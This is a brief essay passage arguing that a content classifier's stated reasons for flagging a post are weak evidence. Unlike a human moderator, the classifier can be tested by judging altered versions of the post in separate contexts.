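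The comparison with humans shows that a false explanation need not be a lie, but it doesn't make the explanation better evidence. A human moderator who says that a post demeans women may be wrong about why she flagged it. Her employer would learn little by showing her the same post about another group, because she would remember the first one. A classifier can judge each version in a separate context, repeatedly, so there is much less reason to rely on its explanation.
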